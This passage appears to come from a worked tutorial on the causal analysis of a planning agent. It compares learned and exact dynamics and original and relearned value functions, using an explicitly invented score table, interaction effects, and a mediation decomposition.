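The 400 episodes with exact values may be the most expensive part. If the planner considers 100 plans at each of 200 decisions, every episode requires 20,000 runs of the controller, or 8 million altogether. The scores here are invented:

| Dynamics | Values | Average score |
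|---|---|---|
| learned | original | 60 |
| exact | original | 20 |
| learned | exact | 65 |
| exact | exact | 95 |
| another run's learned model | original | 55 |
| exact | relearned with exact dynamics | 85 |
| learned | relearned with exact dynamics | 58 |

Exact dynamics lower the frozen agent's score by 40 points, while the control swap lowers it by only 5, so most of the loss does not come from merely changing the part. The interaction between exact dynamics and exact values is 95 − 20 − 65 + 60 = 70. It should be calculated for each seed and then averaged. If its standard deviation across seeds is 15, ten seeds give a standard error of about 4.7, which is small enough to establish an interaction of 70 but not one of 5.

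Suppose the value function's mean error over the queried states is 2 with learned dynamics, 30 after the frozen swap and 6 after relearning. The shift term is then 28 and the learning term is −24. The retrained swap raises the score by 25, which is the sum of a direct effect of −40, a mediated interaction of 67 and a pure indirect effect of −2. The builders should therefore install exact dynamics in the finished robot only if they also install the relearned values. A perfect value function could then add another 10 points.

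The builders still don't know whether the values improved because the simulator gave better rollouts or because the retrained agents visited more useful states. Finding out takes 20 more training runs. For each of the ten original agents, they train two new value functions from its recorded states, one on rollouts in its learned model and the other on rollouts in the simulator. They then test both with exact dynamics. If the first scores about 20 and the second about 85, better rollouts were enough. If both stay near 20, the improvement also required the new states.
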